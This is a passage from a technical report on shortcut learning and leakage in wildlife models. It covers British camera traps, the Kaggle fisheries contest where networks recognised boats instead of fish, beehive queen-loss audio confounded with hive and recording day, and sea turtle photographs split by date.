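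Fergus removed every burst that contained a copy, because deleting only the copies would have left other pictures from the same bursts. This reduced the set to 20,212 images. Some of these could still have come from cameras that had also supplied training pictures. The copies came from 25 of the 51 known contributors, so Fergus repeated the test on 1,850 images from the other 26.

| Model | All remaining images | Contributors with no known overlap |
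|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune-UK v1.2 | 88.8% | 90.5% |
| DeepFaune-UK v1.3 | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepFaune v1.5.0 | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| SpeciesNet | 73.4% | 79.1% |

In these scores, an answer counts as correct if it is right at the level of detail DeepFaune can give, so "squirrel" counts for both red and grey squirrels. If shared cameras had inflated the results of the two British models, those models should have lost ground on the smaller set, but they did not. The original DeepFaune is a helpful comparison because it was not trained on Fergus's archive. DeepFaune-UK v1.2 was 2.6 points behind it on the larger set and 0.6 points ahead on the smaller one. The smaller set is too small to measure differences of that size reliably, and a search for exact copies misses resized ones, but there is no sign of a large effect.

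DeepFaune-UK v1.2 had a macro F1 of 0.991 on crops from its own archive and 0.850 on the MammalWeb images, but this difference overstates the fall at new locations. Macro F1 counts every species equally, including muntjac, a small deer with only three test images, all of which the model got wrong. Without muntjac and red squirrel, which also had only three images, the MammalWeb score is about 0.91. Part of the remaining gap comes from the detector, since the archive test used ready-made crops and the MammalWeb test did not.

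Scenery still lowers these systems' accuracy at new locations, even when the model doesn't associate a place with a species. DeepFaune-UK v1.2 put animal labels, most often "cat", on 848 of the 2,857 images that human reviewers had marked as empty. Version 1.3, which has a newer classifier but the same detector, put animal labels on the same 848 images. In most of them, the detector had mistaken part of the background for an animal, and the classifier, which has no label for "nothing", could only assign a species. In a sample of 48, at least five did contain an animal that the reviewers had missed.

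The British classifier did as well on the MammalWeb images when trained on a tenth of the crops, about 150 per class on average, as when trained on all 42,719. Fergus infers that most of its ability to handle new places came from the pretrained network. If so, more pictures from the same cameras would help little, and a team with time to label a few thousand more should choose them from new sites.

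### Location as evidence about the species

Many ecologists would object to counting any use of location as a fault, as this report has so far, because where an animal was photographed is evidence about what it is. A person who sees a blurred, striped animal in a photo from Kenya doesn't consider tigers. In the British test, DeepFaune identified the animals in two difficult pictures as a raccoon and a chamois, neither of which lives in Britain. A national species list would have ruled out both answers.

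SpeciesNet takes the country as an input and uses it to filter its predictions. Fergus set the filter to the correct country for each African dataset, but SpeciesNet still placed some antelopes in the deer family.

Jeon and colleagues question the emphasis on new locations itself. Most users, they argue, want a model that works at their own cameras, and they usually know which animals to expect there, which is why the benchmark includes species lists. The team enlarged each crop by 50% to keep some of the surroundings. They also trained BioCLIP 2 further on labelled pictures from a single camera and tested it on that camera's later pictures. The effect depended on the training method. With a method suited to few and unevenly distributed examples, average accuracy at 20 cameras rose from 75.8% to 82.2%. Ordinary training lowered it to 53.2%, partly because some species had hardly appeared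 yet.

Other models keep a memory of each camera. Koh and colleagues describe one by Beery and others that stores features of a camera's pictures and uses them to interpret new ones. If the same rock has been in view for months, for example, this memory can help the model recognise it as a rock. The model uses the fixed background to pick out the animal, which is almost the opposite of using the background to identify the species.

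Training a model to identify the camera can be useful. Alsini describes a study in which a model learned to predict the camera as well as the species, and macro F1 at new iWildCam locations rose by 3.1 points. The gain was greatest for rare classes and depended on how closely species were associated with locations in the data. CORAL attempts the opposite, and this method did at least as well. The comparison is loose because the results come from different studies, but it counts against the idea that a model must discard information about the camera to work elsewhere. Such information doesn't always help. In another study in the review, adding temperature, date and location raised accuracy from 98.4% to 98.9%, but a more elaborate way of combining them with the image did worse than the image alone.

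These uses differ from a spurious cue mainly because the information remains valid at the next site. A list of Kenyan mammals applies to a new camera in Kenya, and anyone can read and correct it. If a model learns to link a fallen tree with deer, that link is useless at a site without the tree, or misleading at a site with a similar one, and nobody can look it up.

Accurate information about location can still cause a model to miss a rare species. Under Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of a species after seeing a picture are the odds beforehand multiplied by how strongly the picture favours it. The MammalWeb test images include 2,742 of grey squirrels and three of red squirrels, a ratio of 914 to 1. Suppose that a site has the same proportions and that a picture, taken by itself, favours red by 20 to 1. The combined odds are still about 46 to 1 for grey. Those odds are correct as long as the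 proportions hold, and a model that ignored the proportions would report many red squirrels that weren't there.

If red squirrels start to return, as they have in parts of Ireland and Scotland where pine martens have recovered, the old proportions no longer hold. The model will keep relabelling red squirrels as grey unless the pictures are overwhelmingly clear or someone updates the proportions. A strict filter is worse because it gives an unlisted species odds of zero, however clear the picture is.

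A fixed set of labels can also cause errors at new locations. *Is conservation AI ready?* (2026), a study of species identification in Colombia, notes that unless a classifier can return "unknown", it may label an animal missing from its list as the most similar species on the list. The problem is greatest in surveys meant to find out which species are present.

Location is therefore most useful for routine counts of established species, where the list is current and a rare mistake does little harm. It is risky for detecting invasions, range shifts and returning species, because the list makes the animals of interest seem least likely. A list also helps less when it covers a large area. One for the whole of Britain includes both red and grey squirrels, so it can't help to tell them apart. A list for a single wood would help far more, but it would also go out of date soonest.

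In the British test, both versions of DeepFaune-UK labelled all three images of red squirrels as grey, although the model had separated the two species almost perfectly on pictures from its own archive. The images come from a single burst, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens. No location filter was involved, but one based on local numbers would have made the mistake look more certain. Such mistakes could matter for the feeders discussed in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, which would give contraceptive bait to grey squirrels and must keep out the protected reds. Fergus recommends acting only when the classifier is highly confident of the target species, and first checking it on local pictures of the species it must spare. If a location filter is also used, that confidence should come from the picture alone, and a person should review any conflict between the picture and the local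 list.

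## Fish species predicted from the fishing boat

Knowing the location helps least when people are looking for an animal that shouldn't be there, as they often are in fisheries monitoring. Some fishing boats carry fixed cameras, and people on land review the images to check that the crew is catching tuna, for example, and not protected sharks. In November 2016, The Nature Conservancy, an environmental organisation, opened a competition for models that could identify the fish on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. According to *fishnet kaggle*, the organisers' collection of entries, 2,293 teams had taken part by the time the competition closed on 12 April 2017.

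Several competitors realised during the contest that their models were recognising boats. Their blog posts and forum messages are the main record of the case, and most describe what one person tried, without experimental controls. The AI Incident Database also covers the contest as *Incident 61*, but its only report is an excerpt from a competitor's blog post, Shperber (2017), *What I've learned from Kaggle's fisheries competition*.

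### How a picture gave away the boat

The training set had 3,792 pictures from about a dozen boats. For each picture, a model had to assign probabilities to eight classes: albacore, bigeye tuna, yellowfin tuna, dolphinfish, moonfish, sharks, other fish and no fish. The boats fished in different parts of the sea, where different species live, so their catches differed. The fish could be anywhere in the picture and was often small, while the deck and camera angle stayed much the same on each boat.

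The boats also had different cameras, which produced images of different sizes. In *Kaggle 'The Nature Conservancy Fisheries Monitoring' competition*, a forum thread for students of the fast.ai machine-learning course, one member wrote that each boat had its own image size and that a script on Kaggle could sort the pictures by boat. Another competitor reported that a simple model could predict the species fairly well from the image size alone. This is a metadata-only baseline, a model given only facts like the site, device or time. Its success shows that image size is confounded with species, but not whether a network given the pictures uses that confound.

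The course's notebook, *Fisheries competition*, added the image size to a network that already had the pictures. This helped only early in training. The notebook's explanation, that the network could already identify the boat from the picture, is plausible, but a network that recognised the fish well would not have needed the image size either.

### Scores on familiar and unfamiliar boats

Many competitors started with VGG, an image network already trained on a large collection of general photographs. They set aside a random part of the training pictures as a validation set, to estimate how well the network would do on new ones. Shperber writes that the network could reach around 99% accuracy on this set but did much worse on Kaggle's test.

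Kaggle ranked entries by log loss, the average of −ln(*p*) over all pictures, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct class. A perfect score is 0. A model that gives all eight classes the same probability scores ln 8, or about 2.08.

One member of the fast.ai forum reduced the log loss on validation pictures from 0.30 to 0.20, but the score on Kaggle's early test worsened from 1.08 to 1.15. Much of the gap between validation and test may have come from the random split between training and validation pictures, since many of the pictures were near-identical video frames. Unfamiliar boats were probably not the cause. *Feedback on the nc-fish Kaggle competition*, another competitor's account, states that the boats in the early test were the same as in training, and the competitor who finished eighth agrees. If so, recognising the boat should have helped on that test as well.

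Holding out a whole boat is a better test of whether a model depends on familiar boats. When Shperber's team did this, accuracy fell from 99% to barely better than random guessing. A post in *Kaggle Fishery Competition Discussion*, another fast.ai thread, reports a log loss of around 3 to 4 with one boat held out. Its writer concluded that with the course's basic method "you predict the ships and not the fish".

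A network can score 3 to 4, which is much worse than giving every class the same probability, and still name more fish correctly than chance, because log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. For example, a network that gives the correct class a probability of 99% on half of the pictures and 0.1% on the other half is right half the time, but its log loss is about 3.5. The forum result therefore shows that the network was often confidently wrong on the new boat. Shperber's accuracy figure is better evidence that it recognised few of the fish there.

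Some of the fall may also have come from losing training examples. There were only 67 pictures of moonfish, so holding out one boat's pictures could remove most of that class. For most of the contest, the eighth-placed competitor avoided holding out boats for this reason.

### A final test on new boats

The competition had two stages. In the first, teams submitted predictions for 1,000 test pictures and saw their rank on a public leaderboard. They then submitted their models, which they could no longer change, and Kaggle released more than 12,000 new pictures for the final ranking. According to the eighth-placed competitor, all of these came from unfamiliar boats, and the organisers did not reveal that there would be new boats until two weeks before the end.

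Shperber reports that the best score worsened from about 0.2 in the first stage to 1.06 in the final ranking. The sample submission, a file of placeholder predictions that shows teams the required format, came 30th. It had been 42nd in the preliminary results, according to a post in *Kaggle 'The Nature Conservancy Fisheries Monitoring' competition*. Shperber's entry scored 1.8 and came 126th, so the sample submission must have scored better than 1.8, and therefore better than the 2.08 that equal probabilities would give. The sample file presumably gave every picture the same probabilities, based on how common each class was in the training data.

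Only 391 of the 2,293 teams remained by then, and the placeholder still beat more than nine in ten of them. Their networks may have learned something about fish, though, because under log loss a cautious guess can beat a network that names many fish correctly but assigns near-certain probability to its wrong answers too.

The new pictures were also harder in other ways. The eighth-placed competitor noted that their quality and the size of the fish in them differed considerably from the training set. Comparing ranks helps a little to account for this, because all the teams faced the same pictures. *Feedback on the nc-fish Kaggle competition* describes an entry that ranked 91st of the 391 on the first-stage pictures and 321st in the final ranking. Its maker blames the drop on the network having learned to identify the boats.

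The competitor who finished eighth had located and cropped the fish, and had been third on the public leaderboard. Shperber's conclusion that all or most of the leading first-stage entries were "extremely over fitting" is therefore too strong, at least if it means they were useless on new boats.

The public leaderboard had encouraged teams to rely on the boat. Shperber's team planned to find the fish first and then classify it, but gave up about a week before the deadline because its results on the familiar boats were poor compared with other teams'. A hidden final test is valuable because nobody can tune a model to it, but teams need to know early that it will contain new boats, or they will spend months optimising for the old ones. In *How (and why) to create a good validation set*, Thomas (2017) uses the competition as an example of this problem and advises holding out boats for validation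 when the test consists of new boats.

### Cropping the fish

Cropping helped even on familiar boats. The eighth-placed competitor's best single network for whole pictures had a log loss of 0.84 on the first-stage test. The first attempt at cropping raised this to 1.13, because the model that located the fish often missed it. Better detectors lowered the loss to between 0.5 and 0.7. Some of that improvement probably came from enlarging the animal, as with the camera-trap crops, since the boats in this test had not changed.

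Cropping worked on new boats only if the detector also worked on them. The same competitor tested three detectors on boats held out from training. Faster R-CNN still found most of the fish, but YOLO and SSD failed badly. YOLO's crops had looked as good as Faster R-CNN's on the first-stage test, so a team that checked its detector only on familiar boats could easily have chosen YOLO.

This competitor also used the boat deliberately, reasoning that it indicated the likely catch. When the detector located the fish with low confidence, the system averaged the prediction from the crop with one from the whole picture. This improved scores on familiar boats but made them much worse on new ones. Giving the whole picture less weight would have raised the final rank from eighth to fifth.

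This is the competition's closest evidence to a controlled test, because only the weight changed while the pictures and trained networks stayed the same. It is still imperfect because the whole picture contains the fish as well as the boat.

### What saliency maps can show

The eighth-placed competitor had decided to crop the images to the fish after looking at class activation maps, a kind of saliency map that shows how strongly each region of an image counts towards a particular class in a network's output. In these maps, areas other than the fish counted heavily, and the competitor concluded that the network would fail on new boats.

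The fast.ai notebook reached the opposite conclusion about a different network, whose low-resolution heatmap showed that "the model is finding the fish". Both conclusions may be right, because the notebook's network used larger images, in which the fish was easier to see. But a few examples can't establish how often either network relied on the boat.

A class activation map that highlights the deck is a good reason to suspect a spurious cue, but it doesn't show how many predictions would change without the deck. Each region of the map also draws on a wider area of the picture, so a bright spot beside a fish may partly reflect the fish. These maps came from a version of VGG with different final layers, so they are only indirect evidence about the original network.

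A saliency map that highlights the fish can also be misleading. If one boat's camera tints everything blue, including the fish, a network could identify the boat from the fish's pixels. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) examines whether saliency maps and other explanations help people find a cue they don't already know about, and concludes that they may not. The paper also cites Han and colleagues, who found such methods ineffective for cues that aren't visible in the picture.

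The fisheries competition was an easier case because the deck was visible and people already suspected it was a confound. A background-swap test, which pastes the fish onto another boat's deck, would still have given stronger evidence.

### Whether later datasets hold out boats

The Nature Conservancy helped supply the data for another contest, N+1 Fish, N+2 Fish, in which models had to count, measure and identify fish in videos from New England boats. In Lipstein's *Meet the winners of the N+1 Fish, N+2 Fish challenge*, the runner-up describes noticing that the training and test videos came from the same four boats and giving each video a boat number. The system used this number to choose whether to take a fish's length from the height, width or diagonal of a box around it. This is sensible, since the camera's position affects how a fish lies in the picture, but the system would need new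 settings for a fifth boat. The contest could not show how well any of the entries would work on a new boat.

*The Fishnet Open Images Database* (Kay and Merrifield, 2021) describes a dataset of 86,029 pictures from 73 cameras on tuna boats in the western and central Pacific. About half of the test pictures come from cameras that also supplied training pictures, and the rest come from cameras not used in training. The table shows accuracy for classifying cropped images of fish and average precision (out of 100) for the detectors.

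| Task | Familiar cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Name a cropped fish, 21 classes | 80.3% | 62.4% |
| Name a cropped fish, 10 broader classes | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| Find and name fish, 21 classes | 25.4 | 17.1 |
| Find fish without naming them | 46.6 | 53.0 |

Fish identification was much less accurate on new cameras, but fish detection was slightly better, so the pictures from new cameras were not harder in every respect. A different proportion of tuna cannot explain the whole loss of accuracy. Across all cameras, the 21-class network correctly identified 79.9% of tuna and 41.5% of other fish. At those rates, even a test set containing only tuna would score slightly below the 80.3% for familiar cameras.

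Near-copies of training pictures may still have inflated the 80.3%, because Kay and Merrifield took one frame per second from each video segment and had not yet labelled which pictures belonged to the same sequence.

Some studies still do not test on new boats. In *CatchMonitor*, French, Mackiewicz and colleagues (2026) describe a system that counts the fish trawlers throw back. To test its species classifier, they split 27,897 fish into four groups by video, because neighbouring frames can show the same fish. They did not split them by vessel, and all six vessels supplied both training and test videos for the full system. The best version of the classifier had a balanced accuracy of 53.8%.

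CatchMonitor cuts out each fish along its outline, with a narrow margin, and rotates it to horizontal. This removes most of the deck and much of the information about camera angle, but differences in lighting and camera sharpness remain. An agency that monitors the same six vessels can test the model on new videos from those vessels. If a seventh joins, the agency should first have people count the fish in some of its footage and compare their counts with the model's.

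## Queen loss in beehives confused with the hive and the recording day

A beehive has a queen, or lacks one, for days or weeks at a time, so recordings of the two states usually come from different days. A model can then learn to recognize the day rather than whether the hive has a queen.

A honeybee colony has a single queen, who lays hundreds of eggs a day. Beekeepers call a colony "queenright" if it has a working queen and "queenless" if it has no queen. According to teaching material from Washington State University, a queenless colony produces less brood and may eventually collapse. The workers can sometimes raise a new queen, but if they fail, the beekeeper has to supply one.

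Beekeepers usually check whether a colony has lost its queen by opening the hive. Felsinger (2025) points out in the doctoral thesis *Barriers to generalisation in acoustic hive monitoring* that inspections stress the colony, usually kill some workers and can kill the queen, so beekeepers try to open a hive no more than once a fortnight. Most claim to recognise a queenless colony by its "roar", which may come from workers fanning their wings to spread scent. If a model could recognise the same sound, a cheap microphone could be used to monitor the hive all day without disturbing the bees.

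### Four days of recordings

*Audio-Based Identification of Beehive States* (Nolasco, Terenzi and colleagues, 2018) used 576 ten-minute recordings from microphones inside two hives. Each hive supplied 144 recordings from one whole day with a queen and 144 from one whole day without. According to the documentation of the *Audio-based identification of beehive states dataset* (2019), one hive had no queen on 14 July 2017 and had one on 28 July. The other hive's two days were in 2018.

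Imagine a model that can recognise these four days and nothing else. During training it learns that two of the days go with a queen and two go without. Nolasco and colleagues' random split put 5% of the recordings, about 29, into the test set, and these came from the same four days. The model would label all of them correctly and score 100%, although it had learned nothing about queens. (Recognising the hive alone would not help, because each hive has equal numbers of recordings with and without a queen.)

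The real classifiers did about as well as this imaginary one. Their AUC on the random split was close to 1, in line with earlier reports of perfect classification. They may have recognised the queen's absence, the day or both, and a random split can't show which.

### Scores on the other hive

Nolasco and colleagues also trained classifiers on one hive and tested them on the other, then swapped the hives. They tried a support vector machine, which finds a boundary between two classes of examples, and a more complex convolutional neural network, which learns its own patterns from a picture-like representation of the sound.

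The results depended heavily on how the team represented the sound. The support vector machine had an average AUC of about 0.91 on the other hive when it used 20 MFCCs, which are numbers that summarise the overall shape of the spectrum. Adding features that describe the sound as a sum of simple oscillations raised this to about 0.94. Mel spectra, which give the energy in frequency bands spaced to suit human hearing, transferred badly with both classifiers, and the neural network that used them had an average AUC below 0.5.

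To score an AUC well below 0.5, a model has to respond to a real difference between queenright and queenless recordings, but in the wrong direction. Suppose the queenless day in the training hive was hot, so the bees fanned a lot, and the network learned that fanning means the queen is missing. If the hot day in the test hive was the one with a queen, the network would rank that hive's queenright recordings as more likely to be queenless. If fanning separated the two days completely, the AUC would be 0. Training on the second hive and testing on the first would also reverse the ranking, because the network would learn that fanning means the queen is present.

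A low score therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model relied on a cue tied to the day. The 288 recordings in each hive's test came from only two days, and any two days differ in many ways. A cue unrelated to queens has an even chance of being reversed in the second hive. The bees could also cause a reversal, if losing the queen makes one colony louder and another quieter.

The same reasoning weakens the good scores. A cue such as temperature also has an even chance of being related to the queen's state in the same way in both hives, in which case a model that had learned only about the weather would appear to generalise. Nolasco and colleagues tried eight combinations of features and classifier, so some may well have benefited from such luck. Testing on the other hive changes the colony, the dates and the year together, and within each hive the queen's state never changes without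 the date. Separating the queen's state from the date would require recordings from several days in each state, or from queenless and queenright hives on the same day, rather than more recordings from the same four days.

Data preparation may also have helped the support vector machines. Nolasco and colleagues seem to have rescaled these models' test data using the test hive's own average and spread, whereas they rescaled the network's test data using figures from the training hive. The first method removes any constant difference between the hives. But it requires representative recordings of the new hive both with and without its queen, which a beekeeper doesn't have if the colony has never lost its queen.

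Ormeño-Arriagada, Jiménez and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic Signatures of Hive*, trained on recordings from other projects and tested on two hives in Valparaíso, Chile, so the training and test data came from separate sources. They recorded the test hives on 2 and 9 December 2022. One hive had a queen on both days, and the other was queenless on 2 December but had a new queen by 9 December. Of the 76 test recordings, 19 were of the queenless colony, all from 2 December, and only one queenright recording came from that day. Labelling every recording from 2 December as queenless and the rest as queenright would therefore be correct for 75 of the 76.

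### Ten hives from three collections

Few public datasets offer more variety. *UrBAN* (2024), which describes a newer collection, lists earlier ones with raw audio from two to eight hives. *Bee Together* (Bricout, Leleux and colleagues, 2024) merged three public sources into one dataset of 395,836 two-second clips from ten hives. Two of the hives came from Nolasco and colleagues' study and four from the Smart Bee Colony Monitor collection. The other four supplied few clips and had only one label each.

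Their neural network was right 99.2% of the time on a random split. They then held out each hive in turn and trained on the other nine. The table shows the six hives that had recordings of both states. Balanced accuracy is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Held-out hive | Accuracy | Queenless clips correct | Queenright clips correct | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NU-Hive 1 | 54.2% | 49% | 60% | 54% |
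| NU-Hive 3 | 84.3% | 78% | 91% | 84% |
| Smart Bee 1 | 80.2% | 4% | 90% | 47% |
| Smart Bee 3 | 67.6% | 42% | 72% | 57% |
| Smart Bee 4 | 34.1% | 83% | 27% | 55% |
| Smart Bee 5 | 75.4% | 7% | 99% | 53% |

The plain accuracies look mixed mostly because the Smart Bee hives had a queen in about 87% of their clips. On the first of these hives, the network scored 80% while missing 96% of the queenless clips. By balanced accuracy, the network did clearly better than guessing on only one of the six hives. That hive comes from the four-day dataset, where chance differences in the weather could still explain the result.

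Bricout and colleagues also mapped the clips from the two larger collections so that similar sounds lay close together. The clips formed separate groups by collection and by hive, but not by queen state. The two states lay somewhat further apart in the four-day data than in the Smart Bee data, in which the beekeeper had removed and replaced queens within a few weeks. The average spectra of the two states also differed more in the four-day data. Bricout and colleagues conclude that colony and season affect the sound more than the queen does, and that earlier models may have learned colony and season differences instead of queen state.

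That fits the results on held-out hives. But such a map mainly shows the largest differences, so it could miss a small change that occurs in every colony when it loses its queen.

### Detecting the queen without sound

The Smart Bee collection also includes measurements of temperature, humidity and air pressure. De Luca and Donati (2025), in *Queen Detection in Beehives via Environmental Sensor Fusion for Low-Power Edge Computing*, used only the differences between the values inside and outside the hive. Their model, a set of decision trees, was right 99.4% of the time. Adding the loudness of the hive lowered this to 98.7%.

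De Luca and Donati used a random 80/20 split that kept the proportion of queenless recordings equal in the training and test sets but did not separate the sets by hive or day. They acknowledge that the same hive may appear in both sets and call for tests on unseen hives.

The results for single sensors make the 99.4% look less impressive. Of the 1,420 test recordings, 1,232 had a queen, so always answering "queen present" would score 86.8%. Temperature alone gave 86.9%, humidity 86.8% and pressure 86.7%. De Luca and Donati take these scores to mean that each sensor is useful, but none clearly beat that baseline. Any two sensors together reached about 96% or 97%.

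One explanation is that the combined readings identify the time of the recording. Many hours share a temperature difference of eight degrees, but far fewer share the same temperature, humidity and pressure differences. If the test set contains recordings from shortly before or after those in training, the trees can predict a recording's label from the training recording with the most similar readings. The pressure readings support this explanation. A hive has an open entrance, so the pressure inside and outside should be almost equal, and a measured difference probably comes mostly from the sensors or the way the data were compiled.

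A queenless colony could also regulate its heat and moisture differently, in ways that are visible only when the measurements are combined. Because the bees affect two of the three measurements, this baseline doesn't rely on metadata alone, as predicting the fish from the size of the picture does. It still shows that a model can score 99% on a random split of these recordings without using any audio. A similar score from an audio model on such a split is therefore very weak evidence that the model has learned how a queenless colony sounds.

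The choice of recordings may have made the periods easier to distinguish. In an account on the Davidson Institute website, the beekeeper who collected them describes recording a supposedly queenright hive for a week, then finding that it had lost its queen during that time and built more than ten emergency queen cells. On two other occasions, colonies rejected their new queens. The beekeeper discarded recordings whose label was unclear. This makes the labels more reliable but also removes the transitions, so the remaining periods are further apart in time.

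### Comparing recordings from the same hive

If every colony has its own sound, a model may work better if it detects changes within one hive. Bricout and colleagues tried this by giving their network two clips from the same hive and having it predict whether the queen's state was the same in both. Anything constant about the hive is in both clips, so it can't explain a difference between them. The method needs one clip with a known label, such as one recorded just after an inspection.

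This network was correct at least 98.98% of the time on hives held out from training. The same network had failed on unseen hives when it was given the same kind of pairs but trained to classify the state of each clip.

The result for the two four-day hives means little because each had one day in each state. "Different state" therefore always means "different day", and a network that detects only a change of day would be right every time. The four hives with a single label can't test the method either, because the correct answer for them is always "same".

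The Smart Bee hives provide better evidence. They were recorded on several days in each state, so a network that only detected changes of day would make mistakes whenever it compared two queenright clips from different days. The network scored between 98.98% and 99.98% on these hives. But Bricout and colleagues do not report how far apart in time the paired clips were recorded. If clips with the same label mostly came from the same day, the network could again have succeeded by detecting the day. Removing a queen also requires opening the hive, which can shift a microphone or a frame and change the sound in all later recordings.

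They also tested the network on ten unlabelled hives recorded over about 20 days, assuming that each had kept its queen. The network wrongly reported a change in at most 0.49% of comparisons for any hive. However, a network that always output "same" would have made no mistakes, so the test measures false alarms and not the ability to detect a lost queen. Most comparisons were also between clips recorded only hours apart.

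To reduce false alarms further, Bricout and colleagues suggest requiring four consecutive clips to indicate a change. With a 2% error rate per clip, they calculate a false alarm rate of 0.16 per million. This calculation raises 0.02 to the fourth power, which is correct only if the errors are independent. The four clips are recorded within eight seconds, so a passing lorry or gust of wind can affect all of them, and the true rate is probably much higher.

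Comparing recordings from the same hive is still a promising approach. A simple test would be to take pairs of recordings made a day, a week and a month apart in a hive that kept its queen, and measure how often the network falsely detects a change of queen. Bricout and colleagues expect seasonal changes to cause errors and advise updating the reference clip regularly.

### Eight queens removed on the same day

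Felsinger's experiment included a control that the other datasets lack. It used ten hives in Tuscany, all with the same layout and five sensors each. On 5 August 2023 the beekeepers removed the queens from eight hives and left the other two alone. The analysis covered the period from 27 July to 17 August, during which the eight colonies were rearing new queens.

Models trained on one hive had average AUCs of 0.85 to 0.95 on other recordings from that hive. On the other hives that lost their queens, the averages ranged from about 0.40 to 0.75. On the two control hives, where the right answer was always "queen present", average accuracy was 15% to 35% with hand-designed features and 17% to 46% with features from a pretrained image network.

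Felsinger suggests that the models may have learned cues to the date, such as weather audible in every hive. All eight queens disappeared on the same day, so such a cue would match queen loss in all eight hives, and testing a model trained on some of these hives on another would not reveal the problem. Testing on the control hives can reveal it, because their queens were still present after that day.

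Date appears to have been only part of the problem. A model that used only the date would label recordings "queen present" for the first 9 of the 22 days and "queenless" afterwards. It would be right almost all the time on the other seven treated hives and about 41% of the time on the controls. The real models did far worse on the treated hives. Most also did worse on the controls, so those models must have misclassified some control recordings from before 5 August.

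Differences between colonies probably account for much of the rest. Felsinger mapped the recordings and found that those typical of one colony without its queen could fall in the same region as those typical of another colony with its queen. A model trained on the first colony would be wrong about the second, even on the same day. This finding also supports the possibility that a reversed cue, like the one in Nolasco and colleagues' data, comes from the bees.

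Training on nine hives instead of one raised the AUC on unseen hives by 5 to 15 points. The nine always included both control hives, which gave the models examples of late dates with a queen present. The improvement may have come from the greater variety of colonies, the weaker link between queen loss and date, or both. Removing queens on a different day in each hive would weaken that link much more, because most days would then have recordings both with and without a queen.

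### Thousands of hives and 160 matched pairs

*Acoustic Honeybee Queen-State Detection Under Unseen Conditions* (Abdollahi, Coallier and colleagues, 2026) used data from far more hives. The data came from a Canadian company whose customers record 15 seconds of sound during routine inspections and enter what they find. The dataset has 5,129 recordings from 3,285 hives in 47 apiaries (sites where a beekeeper keeps hives), made between October 2024 and August 2026. The colony was queenless in 10.9% of the recordings.

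The best model used the rhythm with which each frequency band grows louder and softer. Its AUC was 0.81 on unseen hives but fell to 0.63 when the team held out whole beekeeping operations, including all their apiaries.

Holding out a hive still leaves recordings made under similar conditions in the training data. There are about 1.6 recordings per hive but 70 hives per apiary, and hives in one apiary share a beekeeper, probably a recording device, and often the day and weather. If one apiary had many queenless colonies, recognising the apiary would help a model predict the label of a hive that was not in the training data.

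The model could have done this without sound, because Abdollahi and colleagues also gave it the time and geographic location of each recording. They didn't report a model that used only time and location, so it is unclear how much of the 0.81 came from them. The sound must have contributed something, since a model with the same extra information but MFCCs instead of rhythm features reached only 0.70. Location may also have hurt the model at unseen apiaries, where the coordinates were new, so 0.63 could understate what sound alone can do.

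At 0.63, the model isn't yet good enough to replace inspections. It found 27% of the queenless colonies at unseen apiaries, compared with 67% among unseen hives at familiar apiaries. Missing a queenless colony is usually worse than a false alarm, which leads only to an unnecessary inspection.

Another part of the study comes closer to isolating the queen's effect. Abdollahi and colleagues selected 160 pairs of recordings, each with one queenless and one queenright colony, matched on date, time of day and colony size. On average, the queenless colonies were louder in every frequency band, by about 3 decibels below 150 hertz and 1 decibel at the main pitch of the wingbeat. The season can't explain this difference because the dates match.

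Queen loss may still be confounded with how the hive was handled. A beekeeper who can't find the queen may keep searching, and a colony that has been open for longer may be more agitated when the recording starts. Matching on the stage of the inspection, or always recording before opening the hive, would address this. The list of matched properties doesn't include the apiary or the device either, although the one pair shown in detail came from the same apiary, recorded minutes apart.

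The team used the pairs only to describe the sound, but they would also work well for testing the classifier. The test would measure how often the model gives the queenless recording in a pair the higher queenless score. This is the same calculation as AUC, except that each queenless recording is compared only with its own match, so recognising the date no longer helps. With 160 pairs from apiaries absent from training, guessing would score between about 42% and 58% in 95% of such tests, so even a modest ability to detect a missing queen should be distinguishable from guessing.

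## Photographs and sound clips taken close together in time

A camera trap that fires five times in five seconds produces five almost identical pictures. A snorkeller who follows a turtle for a few minutes takes several photographs of it in the same water and light. When software cuts a recording into overlapping windows, neighbouring clips share some of the same sound. If a random split puts some of these items in the training set and others in the test set, the model is tested on items very similar to those it was trained on. Researchers call this leakage, and it probably inflated the scores for familiar sites in the Alberta camera-trap study and for familiar boats in the fisheries contest.

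A model can benefit in two ways from test examples recorded close in time to its training examples. It can match a test picture to its near-copy in the training set without having learned to identify the animal. It can also recognise the day from the light, weather, water colour or background noise, and give the answer that was right for that day's training examples. Deleting near-identical pictures doesn't prevent the second, which still works when the animal has turned round and the pictures no longer look alike.

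*Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of 128 datasets used to test time-series classifiers, found test series identical to training series in 17 of them. In one dataset, these copies made up 37% of the test set. A computer can find exact copies by comparing values, but finding items from the same occasion is harder and usually requires a record of when they were collected.

### Sea turtles photographed over 13 years

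The clearest measurement of the problem comes from *SeaTurtleID2022* (Adam, Čermák and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of 8,729 photographs of 438 loggerhead turtles in Laganas Bay, on the Greek island of Zakynthos. The photographs were taken during 1,221 encounters between 2010 and 2022, with about seven per encounter. The scales on a loggerhead's head form a unique pattern that stays the same for life, so it should be possible to recognise a turtle after many years. However, its colouring and scratches change. The photographers also changed their equipment, using a compact camera until 2013, a better camera from 2014, and an external flash as well from 2018.

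The team grouped the photographs by date and put about 80% of the days into training and tuning and the rest into the test set. Turtles seen only once stayed in training, which left 270 to identify in the test. The team also made a random split by shuffling each turtle's photographs between the sets. Each turtle kept the same number of photographs in each set, so only the dates differed between the two splits. A changed mix of animals, which complicates most comparisons between old and new sites, therefore can't explain a difference in results.

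| Part of the picture | Random split | Split by date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 59.4% | 17.1% | 42 points |
| Flippers | 66.0% | 12.2% | 54 points |
| Whole turtle, cropped | 80.5% | 34.7% | 46 points |
| Head, cropped | 87.2% | 69.2% | 18 points |

The random split would also have misled anyone choosing a method. Crops of the whole turtle score only 7 points below crops of the head on the random split, but 35 points below on new days. Flippers beat the whole image on the random split but come last on new days.

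Image size helps to explain why whole images did so badly. The network shrinks every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, so the average head in a whole image is about 27 pixels wide and 35 high, and its scale pattern is hard to see. Colour, posture and surroundings remain visible, but they are much more useful for identifying the encounter than for identifying the turtle.

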